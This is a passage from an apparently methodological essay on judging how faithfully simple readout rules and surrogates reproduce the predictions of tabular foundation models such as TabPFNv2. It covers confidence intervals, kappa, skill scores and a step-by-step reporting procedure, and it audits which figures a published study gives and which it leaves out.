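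"Faithful" is arguably an incomplete requirement, because an evaluator still has to choose which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. These choices should depend on how the readout rule will be used. The two verdicts on TabPFNv2's vote differ mainly in how they combine results. A user with one new table should care about how often the vote fails badly, so the count of datasets is more relevant. The mean is the right summary of the total number of errors across many tables.

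*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) shows how an average can mislead even within one task. Burger fitted simple logistic models to imitate a neural network around 50 chosen points. The mean squared difference in probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of each point but 0.109 close to the point, which the logistic model was supposed to explain. Burger reports fidelity, the validity of the test inputs and the stability of the explanation separately instead of merging them into one reliability score.

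### Cut-offs, intervals and reference points

A cut-off fixed in advance stops researchers from deciding afterwards what is good enough. But a single estimate can land on the right side of it by luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, therefore counts a cut-off as met only when the lower end of a confidence interval clears it. For an average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1, the simplest interval extends

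$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

on either side, where $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With $\delta = 0.05$, estimating agreement to within 3 points takes about 2,050 test rows, and 200 rows give only ±9.6 points. Exact intervals for yes-or-no scores are narrower, roughly ±4 points for 90% agreement on 200 rows. All of these assume that the researcher fixes the number of rows beforehand. Asiaee also provides wider intervals that remain valid if one keeps checking the results and stops when they look convincing.

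For a claim about tables in general, the number of datasets matters more than the number of rows. The vote's correlation with TabPFNv2 averages 0.890 across 49 datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.114. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.858 to 0.922, which is just above the 0.85 threshold. The audit gives no interval for the vote's accuracy gap, but the counts above imply a standard deviation of at least 10 pp, which would make the interval roughly 2 to 8 pp or wider. With an interval that wide, the benchmark is too small to establish whether the vote's mean gap on tables of this kind is above or below 3 pp.

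Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the datasets as independent. Six of them contain different measurements of the same 2,000 handwritten digits, and two others, breast_cancer and wdbc, are the same table from two sources.

Kappa needs an interval as well. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, resampled test items to estimate how much kappa varies. Their kappa measures whether two classifiers are right or wrong on the same items, not whether they give the same labels. With a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, and no dataset in the audit has many more query rows than that. They also prove that if one classifier copies a share of another's labels and draws the rest at random from the same class frequencies, kappa equals the share it copies. The cut-off of 0.8 thus corresponds to copying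 four labels in five and drawing the fifth at random.

*Beyond accuracy* (2020), which used kappa to compare image networks with people, points out that Cohen's original formula for kappa's confidence interval is wrong. It also rejects Pearson's correlation as a measure of agreement, which is another reason not to reject a readout rule for a low $r$ alone.

One could also derive the cut-off from the data. To test whether part of a language model explains its behaviour on new prompts, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) draws two random resamples of the same test set, scores both, and repeats this 2,000 times. It uses the 95th percentile of the differences between the two scores as the noise floor for judging a shortfall. A shortfall above the floor is real but may be too small to matter, since with enough test rows even a trivial one would exceed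 it.

A reference point helps with that. Burger defines a skill score that compares a surrogate's disagreement $D$ with that of some simple reference rule:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{surrogate}, \text{head})}{D(\text{reference}, \text{head})}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the head, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. Burger uses squared differences in probability, but the formula also works for labels. With kNN on the raw columns as the reference, TabPFNv2's vote scores $1 - 0.126/0.187 = 0.33$ and TabICLv2's prototype rule scores $1 - 0.078/0.183 = 0.57$. TabPFNv2's head, as a surrogate for TabICLv2, scores 0.64. I find these numbers more informative than "87% agreement" because they measure agreement relative to a rule with no access to the network.

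A pass or fail is also not enough for interventions, because the scores depend on how researchers remove components, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes in data or settings can greatly change which components appear to matter, and it calls for researchers to report stability routinely. Similar results from two or three versions of an intervention are much better evidence than a single run.

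### A reporting procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a choice made after seeing the results can distort everything that follows.

1. State which inputs and interventions the claim covers. Fix the rule, layer, distance and any temperature on datasets that play no part in the scoring.
2. Report argmax agreement with an interval, for each dataset as well as on average.
3. Report kappa with an interval, and say how many datasets leave it undefined.
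4. Give the agreement of a rule that doesn't use the network, and of a different network.
5. Report the accuracy gap for each dataset, next to the network's lead over a simpler model.
6. Compare the probabilities, with at least one measure that is sensitive to confidence.
7. Keep only the components that the rule names and measure agreement again, with more than one method of removal.
8. Repeat the comparison on changed inputs without refitting any choices.

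Here is what the audit provides for TabPFNv2's vote at each step:

| Step | Published figures | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed choices | Layer 9 has the sharpest attention on all 49 datasets | A check on datasets not used to choose the layer |
| 2. Agreement | 0.874 on average; 0.728 to 0.996 on six larger datasets | Interval; values for the other 43 datasets |
| 3. Kappa | "Pass" up to eight classes, "borderline" for ten | Every value |
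| 4. Reference points | 0.813 for kNN on raw columns; 0.934 for TabICLv2 | Agreement of XGBoost with TabPFNv2 |
| 5. Accuracy gap | 5.0 pp on average; TabPFNv2 leads XGBoost by 2.6 pp | Interval; gap for each dataset |
| 6. Probabilities | r = 0.89; calibration error 0.201, against 0.043 for the head | KL divergence; results with a fitted temperature |
| 7. Intervention | Flattening layer 9 lowers accuracy from 0.874 to 0.488 | Agreement when only the vote remains; a control for general damage |
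| 8. Changed inputs | Agreement of 0.837 with 1,000 context rows and 0.851 with up to 1,500 | Agreement on the eight kinds of altered table |

Most of the missing entries in this table would take little extra computation to fill. The kappas, the intervals, the KL divergence and the gap for each dataset need only the predictions that Biloš and colleagues already computed, and they have also fitted XGBoost to the same tables. Steps 7 and 8 need new runs of the network, but these are small models. Activation patching, the paper's most compute-intensive set of interventions, took about 18 GPU-hours.
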